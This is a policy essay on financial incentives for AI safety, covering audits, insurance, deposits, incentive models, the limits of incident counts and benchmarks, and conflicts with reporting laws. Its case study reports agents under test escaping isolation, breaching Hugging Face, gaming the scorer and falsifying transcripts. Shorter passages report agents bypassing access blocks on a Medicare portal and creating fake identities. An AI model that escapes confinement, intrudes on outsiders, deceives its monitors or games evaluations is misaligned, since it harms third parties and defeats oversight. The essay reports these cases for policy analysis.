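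SB 813 deals with part of this. A verification organisation may charge market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result of the assessment, and the organisation must stay free of the developer's control. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have a compromising financial interest. People can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from working for the company for a year after the audit, but the summary of the signed version mentions only the period of the audit.

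None of these rules prevents a developer from hiring a more agreeable auditor next year. California could fix this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers, though it would give up the competition between certifiers that Ball values. The federal FRONTIER Act, which has a similar weakness, would make the largest developers hire a licensed verification organisation. The audit would then be a minimum requirement, so a developer could earn a reward only by doing more.

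### Insurance, deposits and executive pay

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) would require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, whereas a certifier that approves a dangerous model may lose its reputation. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion claim. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so a safeguard that halves the chance would justify a premium about $10 million lower. LawAI adds that insurers can have better incentives than the people they insure. A fireproof house also protects its neighbours, and a company that insures the whole street gains from that even though the homeowner doesn't. An insurer that covered several AI developers would likewise gain when a safety method spread from one to another.

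Insurers don't seem eager to cover AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked the government for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says insurers are retreating mainly because they can't see which models their customers run, how customers govern those models or whether the safeguards customers claim exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify such claims. Verification may be easier with frontier developers, because there are few of them and an insurer could demand access as a condition of cover. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and losses from the worst catastrophes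 could exceed any insurer's capital.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who founded a nonprofit to promote audits, expects insurers, investors and large business customers to start demanding them. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in audits, among his funders. Under Ball's proposal, however, insurers would have less reason to ask for safeguards, because certified developers would be immune from misuse claims and insurers would have fewer losses to cover.

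A refundable deposit would come closest to paying for results. A developer could deposit, say, $1 billion when it releases a model and get the money back after two years if the model has not contributed to certain defined harms. Since 1977, federal law has required coal-mining companies to post a similar bond before they dig, which the regulator releases as they restore the land. If the AI developer's cost of capital were 8% a year and the deposit earned no interest, the developer would give up about $160 million over the two years even if nothing went wrong. It could not escape the penalty by going bankrupt, because the government would already have the money. But it may be very hard to prove that a model contributed to a cyberattack, whereas an inspector can see whether a mining company has refilled a pit. The rarest and worst harms would also probably not occur within two years, so careless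 developers would usually get their deposits back.

A legislature could copy the condition California imposes on electricity companies and require AI developers' boards to tie executive bonuses to safety. This would cost little because it targets the few people who decide when to release a model. As at Edison, the result would depend on how much of an executive's wealth the safety score affects. If an executive owns $500 million of the company's shares and an early release raises the price by 1%, she gains $5 million, which would outweigh a $2 million safety bonus. Making her wait a long time before selling her shares, as Wara suggests for utility executives, would help more than a larger bonus.

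### What two models predict

There is no record yet of governments paying AI developers for safety, so economists and computer scientists have to use models. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model teams racing for a large prize. A team that takes safety precautions moves at speed 1. A team that ignores them moves at a higher speed, s, but runs a risk, r, of a disaster in which it loses everything it has gained. Teams copy whichever strategy has been most successful.

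If every team is careless, they all finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − r. Carelessness is therefore better for the group when s × (1 − r) > 1, or r < 1 − 1/s. But a careless team that races a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness spreads whenever r is below 1 − 1/(3s). If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is below 33%, the group does best if every team is careless. When it is above 78%, teams choose safety without any incentive. Between the two, the teams would be better off if all were careful, but most end up careless.

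A careful team can give up h of its own speed to raise another careful team's speed by g. The upper threshold then falls to 1 − (1 + g − h)/(3s). If g is 0.3 and h is 0.1, it falls from 78% to 73%, so rewards shrink the problem a little. Punishment, which slows careless rivals down, usually works better in this middle range and can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. Unlike rewards, though, strong punishment can also suppress fast development when the risk is low. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how large the risk is, and that punishment may be better when the risk is clearly high.

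This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that a disaster ruins only the careless team. If the public also suffered, the range in which speed is best would shrink, and the case for rewards under uncertainty would weaken. The incentives in the model also come from rival teams rather than a regulator. A government could help careful teams without slowing any of them down, and in this example they would win outright if that help raised their speed above 1.5. Extra computing power might do this, but cash would do it only if the teams could use it to go faster.

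Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies ordinary commerce instead of a race. One developer sells access to its model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Accidents, like bad legal advice to a customer, cost the agencies money. The developer invests in safety first, then bargains with each agency over the fee, and the agencies can add safety training of their own. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

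a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the developer's safety data, k is the agency's own, b is the cost of imperfect training and β measures how quickly more data helps. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data is less useful for the agency's particular task.

The developer bears none of the accident costs in the main version of the economic model, but it still invests in safety because agencies will pay more for a safer AI model. It may invest too little, since bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. The agencies tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants to be cheaper than its competitors.

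Fines and subsidies both raise investment. As long as the agencies are adding their own data, the total effective safety data is proportional to (b/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is what the agencies pay for each piece of data. If β is 1, a 20% subsidy raises the total by about 12%, and so does a fine that makes accidents 25% more costly. The fine lowers profits, and if it is too heavy, companies may stop using the model. The subsidy raises profits but needs public money. It also has to go to the right company, because once the developer has supplied so much data that the agencies add none, only a subsidy to the developer has any effect.

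Tsoy assumes that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly, so the analysis leaves out the relabelling that makes a safety tax credit difficult in practice. It also excludes catastrophic risks, and the accidents it covers mostly harm the companies using the AI, which gives them a reason to pay for safety that they would lack if the harm fell on strangers. The results are therefore more useful for a policy on unreliable chatbots than for one on AI models that could help someone build a weapon.

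### How large would a reward have to be?

In May 2026 Anthropic stated a yearly revenue run rate (its recent revenue projected over a full year) of $47 billion. That is about $3.9 billion a month, or $129 million a day. If a safety measure delayed a new model by a month, the company would lose at most $3.9 billion in revenue that month, because it would keep selling its existing models. The eventual loss could be larger if customers left for good.

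Several of the rewards look small beside this. The sums below are illustrative, apart from Michigan's limit on its outage scheme:

| Reward | Assumption | Value in a year | Time to earn it in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan's entire outage scheme | Maximum for 2026 | $10 million | 2 hours |
| Lower insurance premium | The safeguard described above | $10 million | 2 hours |
| Reduced EU fine | 10% chance of the maximum fine, cut by a third | $47 million | 9 hours |
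| Tax credit | 20% of $500 million in safety research | $100 million | 19 hours |
| Immunity from misuse claims | 1% chance of a $20 billion judgment | $200 million | 37 hours |
| Purchase credit | 10% on half of all sales | $2.35 billion | 18 days |

Only the purchase credit is worth close to a month's revenue, and that money goes to customers first. Immunity could be worth much more if courts were severe, but no developer can lose more than the company is worth.

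This comparison makes the rewards look too small, though. A reward is nearly all profit, but a company has to pay for computing power out of its revenue. Delaying a model also loses only the revenue that model would have added. If a new model would have raised revenue by 10%, a month's delay costs about $390 million and a week's delay about $90 million. The $100 million tax credit would then cover an extra week of testing.

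A credit for research spending pays a developer the same amount whether or not it delays a release by a week. To affect the release date, the reward would have to depend on something that takes time, such as finishing an outside test before the model goes on sale. A fixed sum might persuade a developer to accept a week's delay but be far too small if the test finds a problem that takes three months to fix.

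## Which measures of AI safety could a payment rest on?

A reward for finishing an outside test pays a developer the same amount whatever the test finds. To pay for safer models, a government needs a measure of safety. The candidates fall into four groups: harm that AI systems have caused, near misses and unauthorised actions by models, test results, and procedure, such as how long a developer takes to fix a reported fault. The table judges them by four qualities, adapted from the Synapse handbook's criteria for a utility metric:

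| | Can a regulator count it? | Is it objective? | Does the developer control it? | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded harm | Yes, but the worst harms are very rare | Usually, once the cause is known | Partly, since users cause harm too | Yes, through the victim |
| Near misses and unauthorised actions | Only after defining what one event is | No, severity is a judgement | Mostly | Only if the event affected an outsider or an outsider ran the test |
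| Test results | Yes | It depends on the scoring rule | Yes | Yes, if an outsider runs the test |
| Procedure | Yes | Mostly, if the rules define the dates | Yes | Mostly, from records |

Procedure does best in this comparison, but it is also the furthest from what the public wants, which is less harm.

### How much a year's record can show

A year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence of safety. Suppose catastrophes are independent and each developer causes them at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in n developer-years (the number of developers times the years of observation) is then e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. For five developers watched for one year, the bound is 3/5 = 0.6, a rate at which the five would together cause three catastrophes a year on average. To bring the bound down to 1%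 a year, a regulator would have to watch the same five companies for sixty years, and their models would change completely in that time.

A yearly bonus for avoiding catastrophe would barely distinguish between developers with different levels of risk. A developer with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe would receive it in 99 years out of 100 on average, and one with a 5% risk would receive it in 95. A penalty after a catastrophe doesn't have this problem, because the government only has to prove who was responsible, not estimate how likely a catastrophe was.

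Smaller incidents are common enough to count, but luck still has a large effect. Suppose a developer can expect 20 reportable incidents a year. If they happen independently, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution with a standard deviation of about 4.5, the square root of 20. A deadband of half a standard deviation runs from 17.8 to 22.2, so the developer earns a reward for 17 incidents or fewer. It would do so by chance in about 30% of years without any improvement in safety. If it cuts its expected rate by a tenth, it earns the reward in 47% of years, and if it cuts the rate by a quarter, in 75%. A developer with 20 incidents could also reach 17 by reclassifying three, and Edison's hidden injuries show how easily that can happen.

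AI incidents are probably less independent than this, because thousands of copies of one model share the same faults. Clusters of incidents would make the yearly count vary more, so a deadband based on the Poisson figure would be too narrow. The count also rises with use, so if a developer's sales double and nothing else changes, 20 incidents become about 40. Edison's scheme dealt with this by dividing injuries by hours worked. A regulator could divide AI incidents by the hours models spend on tasks, but only the developer has that figure.

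### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a copy of a model that worked through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and ran the agents on isolated computers. The agents escaped through Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages.

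Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They estimate in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

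Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) without knowing whose model was responsible. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models on 20 July, after an alert about its systems the day before led it to stolen Hugging Face credentials. This fits what unnamed sources said in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over.

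How late was OpenAI? California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If OpenAI had told the state on the day it told the public, 21 July, the answer would depend on when the clock started:

| Clock starts | What OpenAI had noticed | Days until 21 July | Within 15 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | 56 | No |
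| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents probing the internal network | 24 | No |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory | 16 | No |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of Artifactory credentials | 2 | Yes |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | 1 | Yes |

The first three dates concern events in OpenAI's own systems before the agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. But OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led it to respond sooner. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. On 27 June the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped, and the managers who handled the 5 July alert didn't know what the message board meant.

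If timing starts when senior managers understand an incident, a company gains when its staff don't pass on bad news. Starting at the first logged alert avoids this, but gives the company a reason to set fewer alerts. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum level of monitoring.

### One attack or 17,000 events

The attack is hard to date, and it is also hard to decide how many incidents it counts as. It was one intrusion, but the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) divides the whole affair into 16 events. The agents used systems or accounts at three or more outside organisations and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In a scheme that pays for 17 incidents or fewer, counting the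 attack as 16 incidents instead of one would make a large difference.

California's SB 53 might not count this attack as a critical safety incident. The law's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, but the attack injured nobody. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by making it look as if they had run a different command. A regulator could argue that this meets the definition, though OpenAI could reply that all the falsification METR saw was on a small scale.

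Developers do control some of the causes of incidents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Removing impossible tasks, or training agents to give up on them, might have prevented much of the trouble. But a payment based on incident counts would also reward OpenAI for reducing incidents by running fewer tests, which would leave it knowing less about what its models can do.

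The case also shows a difficulty with tying payments only to incidents that an outsider can confirm. Hugging Face could prove that someone had attacked it, but it couldn't identify the model without OpenAI's help. If OpenAI had found nothing in its own records, the attack might not have counted against any developer.

### Small incidents and other people's tests

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, includes an event on Australia's Medicare portal that it dates to 18 June 2026. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated access blocks, entered non-public areas of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and wrote files to an internal server. Officials knew of no access to personal information. OpenAI notified the Australian government, but a regulator couldn't calculate a reporting delay from the summary, which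 doesn't give the date of the notification or establish who noticed the event first.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, described a much smaller case that August. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. In a simple count, this incident would equal the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator could weight incidents by severity, for example 1 point for the gym and 1,000 for Hugging Face. But then the yearly total would depend almost entirely on whether one large event happened, and the problem of rare events would return.

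Some unauthorised actions happen while another organisation is testing the model. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, disclosed several from its own security tests. They involved agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one case an agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems. Because AISI ran the tests, this evidence doesn't depend on the developer's word. But AISI also chose the tasks and set up the environment, so the developer controlled only part of what happened. A developer charged for each such event would have a good reason not to give AISI its next model.

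That worry is realistic, because it already affects what investigators write. METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting in outsiders influenced some of its decisions in drafting its report on Hugging Face, but it stands by its conclusions. It took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth in the investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says that, apart from cases it notes, OpenAI cut nothing important to its conclusions.

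Checking incidents this carefully is slow. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse and relied heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. METR estimates that a full investigation into the causes of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A regulator could investigate one or two serious events a year this way, but probably not every incident in a count of 20.

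Near misses might be more useful if companies weren't paid a bonus for having few of them, since such a bonus rewards companies for not reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report both actual harms and near misses, which the incident databases of the time left out. Only developers that contribute safety information would receive what others contribute, which would reward companies for reporting.

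### Why safety tests can measure something else

A regulator can run the same test on every model as often as it likes, so results are not scarce. It is harder to tell whether a good score means that a model is safe. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely models' scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, correlate with their general ability.

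They took 26 chat models and combined their results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. The formula gave each test the weight that best captured the differences between models, and the score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Then they compared the models' order on this score with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to look less safe. These are some of the results:

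| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Bias, when the text contains the answer | 76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | Bias, when the text doesn't contain the answer | −37.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
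| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS was about as good a test of general ability as they were. A bonus for a high TruthfulQA score would pay developers for making their models more capable, which they do anyway. A developer could earn a bonus for a good WMDP score by removing dangerous knowledge from a powerful model, but a developer with a weak model would earn it without doing anything.

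A regulator could instead pay only for the part of the score that capability doesn't explain. If models of a given capability usually score 70 and one scores 76, the payment would depend on the extra 6 points. But it takes many models to establish what is usual, and there are only about five frontier developers. Estimates from a few models can be unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation between one safety score and a common knowledge test was 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for twenty.

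The 2024 study used models that are now old, but newer work confirms part of its findings. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model. Benchmarks labelled with the same safety concept also often ranked the models quite differently. None of them is necessarily wrong, since "bias" can mean several things, but a regulator's choice of benchmark would also determine which developers it paid.

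An average of several safety tests can hide a decline on one of them. HELM Safety, a widely used evaluation, reduces five benchmarks to one number that people commonly read as a measure of a model's safety, according to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal* (2026). If a model becomes 10 points easier to trick into helping criminals and 10 points better on a bias test, the average stays the same.

### How the scoring rule changes the winner

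Wang and colleagues found that a system with no judgement at all could beat real models on one safety test. The test, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and decide whether each was safe. Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A system that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so

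F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of the 21 models scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. Averaging a model's accuracy on the safe records with its accuracy on the unsafe records gives the same system only 0.5, no better than a coin toss. The models date from 2024 and 2025, but the flaw comes from how F1 is calculated, so it would affect a payment based on F1 for any model.

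Three of the tests also produced different winners among the same 18 models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It was the worst at recognising safe records on R-Judge and the second worst on InjecAgent, which tests whether a model resists malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails, so a small model may look safe partly because it is incompetent.

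A model's score also depends on how the regulator counts answers that the scoring program can't read. InjecAgent's usual score leaves them out, and for one model only 38.7% of the answers were readable. In a test of 300 items, that would leave 116 readable answers. If attacks succeeded in 12 of them, the model would score 90%. The model would score 96% if the regulator counted every unreadable answer as safe, and 35% if it counted them all as successful attacks.

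Most developers of AI benchmarks don't estimate how uncertain their results are. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such estimates, a regulator can't set a sensible deadband.

### When the test differs from real use

Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. The ExploitGym agents reasoned at length about the scorer, a behavior OpenAI calls metagaming. They thought it would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, so some of them worked on ways to falsify the record. These agents were trying to pass a hacking test, but a model that reasoned this way about a safety test could refuse every harmful request during the test and agree to some of them later.

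The agents were also wrong about the scorer. The published version of ExploitGym requires an agent to find the hidden text by exploiting the intended flaw, but OpenAI's version checked only the text. An agent that got the text some other way would fail the published version but pass OpenAI's. The rules for a payment would therefore have to specify the exact scoring program as well as the name of the test.

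A low score on a test of dangerous abilities, such as ExploitGym, is reassuring, so a bonus for low scores would give developers a reason not to test their models very hard. Of the twelve companies' safety policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), only seven include a commitment to tests that bring out a model's full ability.

Most safety tests are also much simpler than the situations that worry people. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 68% of safety benchmarks use a single exchange with a model. Such tests could not have predicted the Hugging Face attack, which developed over several days as hundreds of agents shared ideas.

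Resistance to misuse is the most promising of the test results. On the three jailbreak tests in the 2024 study, more capable models did slightly worse, so a developer couldn't earn a reward just by building a larger model. Wang and colleagues also found that AgentHarm results agreed fairly well with those of a separate jailbreak test. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for the models' knowledge, though the estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, so a regulator would also have to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

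Arbel would certify this kind of resistance and three other properties: resistance to deceptive alignment (in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims), interpretable reasoning, and safeguards against autonomous misuse. Certifiers could use existing tests to start on the first of the four. There is much less agreement on how to measure the other three, and the falsified transcripts suggest that deception will be especially hard to test for.

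### A fast repair can leave the danger in place

The time a developer takes to fix a reported fault is easy to measure, but a quick fix can leave other flaws open. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of Artifactory, and it took the service offline the same day. By the end of the next day it had blocked the vulnerable paths, removed the shared password from new work and told Artifactory's maker about the flaw. Almost any scheme would give a fix in about a day the top score. But OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

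Other procedural measures don't distinguish between developers. All twelve policies METR compared in December 2025 included safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, so a bonus for having them would have paid every company for what it already did. Nine had conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. A bonus might persuade the remaining companies to add those conditions, but a company gives up nothing until a condition is met. Companies also usually set the thresholds themselves, as SB 53 allows.

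### What could carry money now

A government could start with modest payments for fixing faults that outsiders report. A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards knows when she reported it, and can test the model again after the developer says it is fixed. The regulator could base the payment on the share of serious faults fixed within 30 days, but pay only after a second test some weeks later with variations on the original attack. The second test would catch some repairs that block the original attack but not similar ones. This measure would still miss faults that nobody outside the company has found.

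Developers could also be paid for warning the victim and the regulator quickly, because both know when they received the warning. The delay should be measured from the first logged alert that staff traced to a model's unauthorised action. OpenAI would have received nothing for the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face knew about it before OpenAI did. Only developers that gave warning sooner than existing reporting deadlines require would be paid.

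A developer could also earn a payment for letting a public body such as AISI finish a full test before release, whatever the result. The rules would have to set out how much time and access the testers get, and the developer should not lose money over incidents during the test. If the testers found a serious danger, the regulator would use its ordinary powers.

Confirmed harm to outsiders can carry a fine or damages, case by case. It is a poor basis for a yearly bonus because either the events are too rare or the count depends too much on luck and on how events are classified.

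For now, counts of incidents and near misses should therefore be published but not tied to payments, with a large fine for concealing them. Benchmark scores should be treated the same way, and published with the exact scoring rule, the number of unreadable answers, the margin of error and the correlation with capability. Resistance to misuse is the first of these benchmarks that might later affect payments. A public body would need to test the product that customers use, with secret prompts that it changes every year and a matching set of harmless requests. After three or four years of published results, the regulator could set a deadband, a range of scores that triggers no payment.

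## Where do incentives conflict with obligations already in force?

From January 2027, New York will require large AI developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. If the state also paid them to report quickly, a badly designed payment could weaken that duty. Utility regulators have run into this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency responsible for reactor safety, has also faced it, because states were rewarding nuclear plants for their output.

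### Paying for what the law already requires

A utility has to obey its regulator's orders with or without a reward, as Legal Planet's *Unintended Consequences Create Challenges for Utility Regulators* points out. Paying companies to meet a legal duty therefore achieves nothing unless they were breaking the law. Suppose five developers each have ten reportable incidents a year, and the state pays $100,000 for every report that arrives within the required 72 hours. If the developers already comply, the state spends $5 million a year on reports it would have received anyway.

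Paying only for results beyond what the duty requires reduces this waste but doesn't remove it. Suppose the state pays only for reports that arrive within 24 hours, and the money raises the share of reports arriving that early from 20% to 60%. The state now spends $3 million on 30 early reports, but ten of them would have been early without the money, so each of the 20 additional early reports has cost $150,000.

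California's test of necessity also limits rewards, as would the Michigan staff's proposal to withhold net rewards from utilities that miss existing standards. A condition like Michigan's stops a company from collecting a bonus while it breaks the law, but if a single violation costs a developer a $10 million bonus, the developer has a strong incentive to hide or dispute it. A graduated deduction would be safer, for example 10% of the bonus for a late filing and all of it for concealment.

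"Beyond the duty" is harder to define for AI developers because California lets them write their own safety frameworks. Suppose a developer usually spends six weeks on outside testing. If its framework promises six weeks, a bonus for extra testing pays nothing until the seventh. If it promises only three, the bonus pays for three weeks of testing that the developer would have done anyway. The government should measure extra testing from a single minimum that it sets for all developers.

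That minimum may also go out of date. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from LawAI, describes a 1992 American home-taping law that Congress wrote with digital tape recorders in mind. Few households bought the recorders, and a court later held that the law didn't cover an early MP3 player. The article recommends frequent reviews and a clear statement of each rule's purpose.

A reward also gives companies a reason to resist stricter law. Arbel hopes legislators will eventually require the practices that work, but a developer paid $20 million a year for a voluntary test would lose that money if the test became mandatory. The reward should have an expiry date from the start, and it should end earlier if the law begins to require the practice before then.

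### Does payment weaken a sense of duty?

People sometimes do less of something once money is involved. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied day-care centres in Haifa that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. About 51% said yes, but only about 25% did when the question included compensation.

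This evidence is only partly relevant to AI developers, because it concerns individuals who faced small sums or answered a survey, whereas a company has shareholders and already makes most of its decisions with money in mind. The effect may be stronger for a company's staff. An engineer who reports dangerous results because she thinks it is right might hesitate if a report would cost her colleagues a bonus, or might come to see reporting as a service the company sells. Paying the company rather than individual employees would reduce this risk, unless the company passes the incentive on through its own bonuses, as Edison did.

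Incentive payments can also displace a regulator's scrutiny. *Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Power Plants by State Regulators* (Martin, Baker and Olson, 1991), a survey for the NRC, found that incentive programmes often replaced routine reviews of whether a utility had spent its money prudently. If the plant met its performance standard, the state generally assumed that its managers had been prudent. Utilities and regulators both liked the predictability of a formula, but a review can find problems that nobody had thought to measure. Legal Planet recommends that regulators instead increase their oversight when they introduce an incentive, and that they ask skilled analysts beforehand to work out how it could go wrong.

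### When measured work takes staff from other work

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why people may neglect work that carries no bonus. Workers often have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Time spent on one task isn't available for another, so the larger the reward for the measured task, the more a worker gives up by working on the rest. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching clear speaking. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus when an important part of the job is hard to measure, even if the bonus would improve the measured part.

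Suppose an AI developer has 100 safety staff. It assigns x of them to measured work, such as fixing faults that outsiders report, and the rest to unmeasured work, such as looking for signs that a model is deceiving its developer. Each kind of work has diminishing returns, so that

total safety = √x + √(100 − x)

The best split is 50/50, which gives total safety of √50 + √50 = 14.1. Suppose a government bonus then doubles the company's private return on measured work. The company chooses x to maximise 2√x + √(100 − x), which gives x = 80. Total safety falls to √80 + √20 = 13.4, but the measured part rises from 7.1 to 8.9, so a regulator that looked only at that part would think the bonus had worked.

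Hiring more staff can make up for the loss. If the bonus multiplies the return on measured work by m, the company needs to increase its safety staff by ((m − 1)/(m + 1))² to restore the original level of safety:

| Return on measured work | Split of staff | Total safety with 100 staff | Extra staff needed to restore 14.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50/50 | 14.1 | None |
| 1.5 times | 69/31 | 13.9 | 4% |
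| 2 times | 80/20 | 13.4 | 11% |
| 3 times | 90/10 | 12.6 | 25% |

Small bonuses do little damage in this example. Less than 1% more staff would offset the effect of a 20% increase in the return. The example assumes that the company started with the best split. If it was neglecting the measured work, a bonus could improve total safety without any hiring.

Whether the bonus diverts resources from unmeasured work depends mainly on whether the company can expand. If 50 people on each task had been the most profitable choice before, and the company could hire any number of equally good people at the same salary, the bonus would raise the measured team to 200. The other team would stay at 50, because its work would be worth as much to the company as before. Diversion arises when resources are scarce, so it is likely to matter for AI developers, whose experienced safety researchers, computing power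 and weeks before a release are all limited.

The best remedy is to set a minimum for the resources given to unmeasured work. A government can't easily measure progress on detecting deception, but an auditor can count the people and computing power assigned to it. If a developer had to keep both at their previous level to qualify for the bonus, it could expand the measured work only by adding resources. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving measured and unmeasured tasks to different people, so that the bonus doesn't affect how anyone divides their time. This would help, but managers could still move money between the teams.

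### A bonus for few incidents and a duty to report them

A bonus for having few incidents conflicts with a duty to report them. Edison, for example, hid injuries under a similar bonus. Suppose a state pays a developer $10 million if it reports 17 incidents or fewer in a year, and the developer has just had its eighteenth. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If concealment counts as one violation and the developer keeps the bonus, hiding the incident leaves it $9 million better off, even if it is certain to be caught and fined the maximum.

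Making the developer repay the bonus if caught reduces the incentive to conceal but doesn't remove it. As in the Edison calculation, the expected gain from concealment is (1 − q)B − qF, where B is the bonus, F the fine and q the chance of detection. With a $10 million bonus, a $1 million fine and a 20% chance of detection, this is $8 million − $0.2 million = $7.8 million. Removing the gain would take a fine of at least B(1 − q)/q, or $40 million. At the same chance of detection, California's $1 million fine could deter concealment only for bonuses up to $250,000, and New York's $3 million maximum for later violations only for bonuses up to $750,000. Neither bonus would mean much to a frontier developer, so existing fines are far too low to support a serious bonus of this kind.

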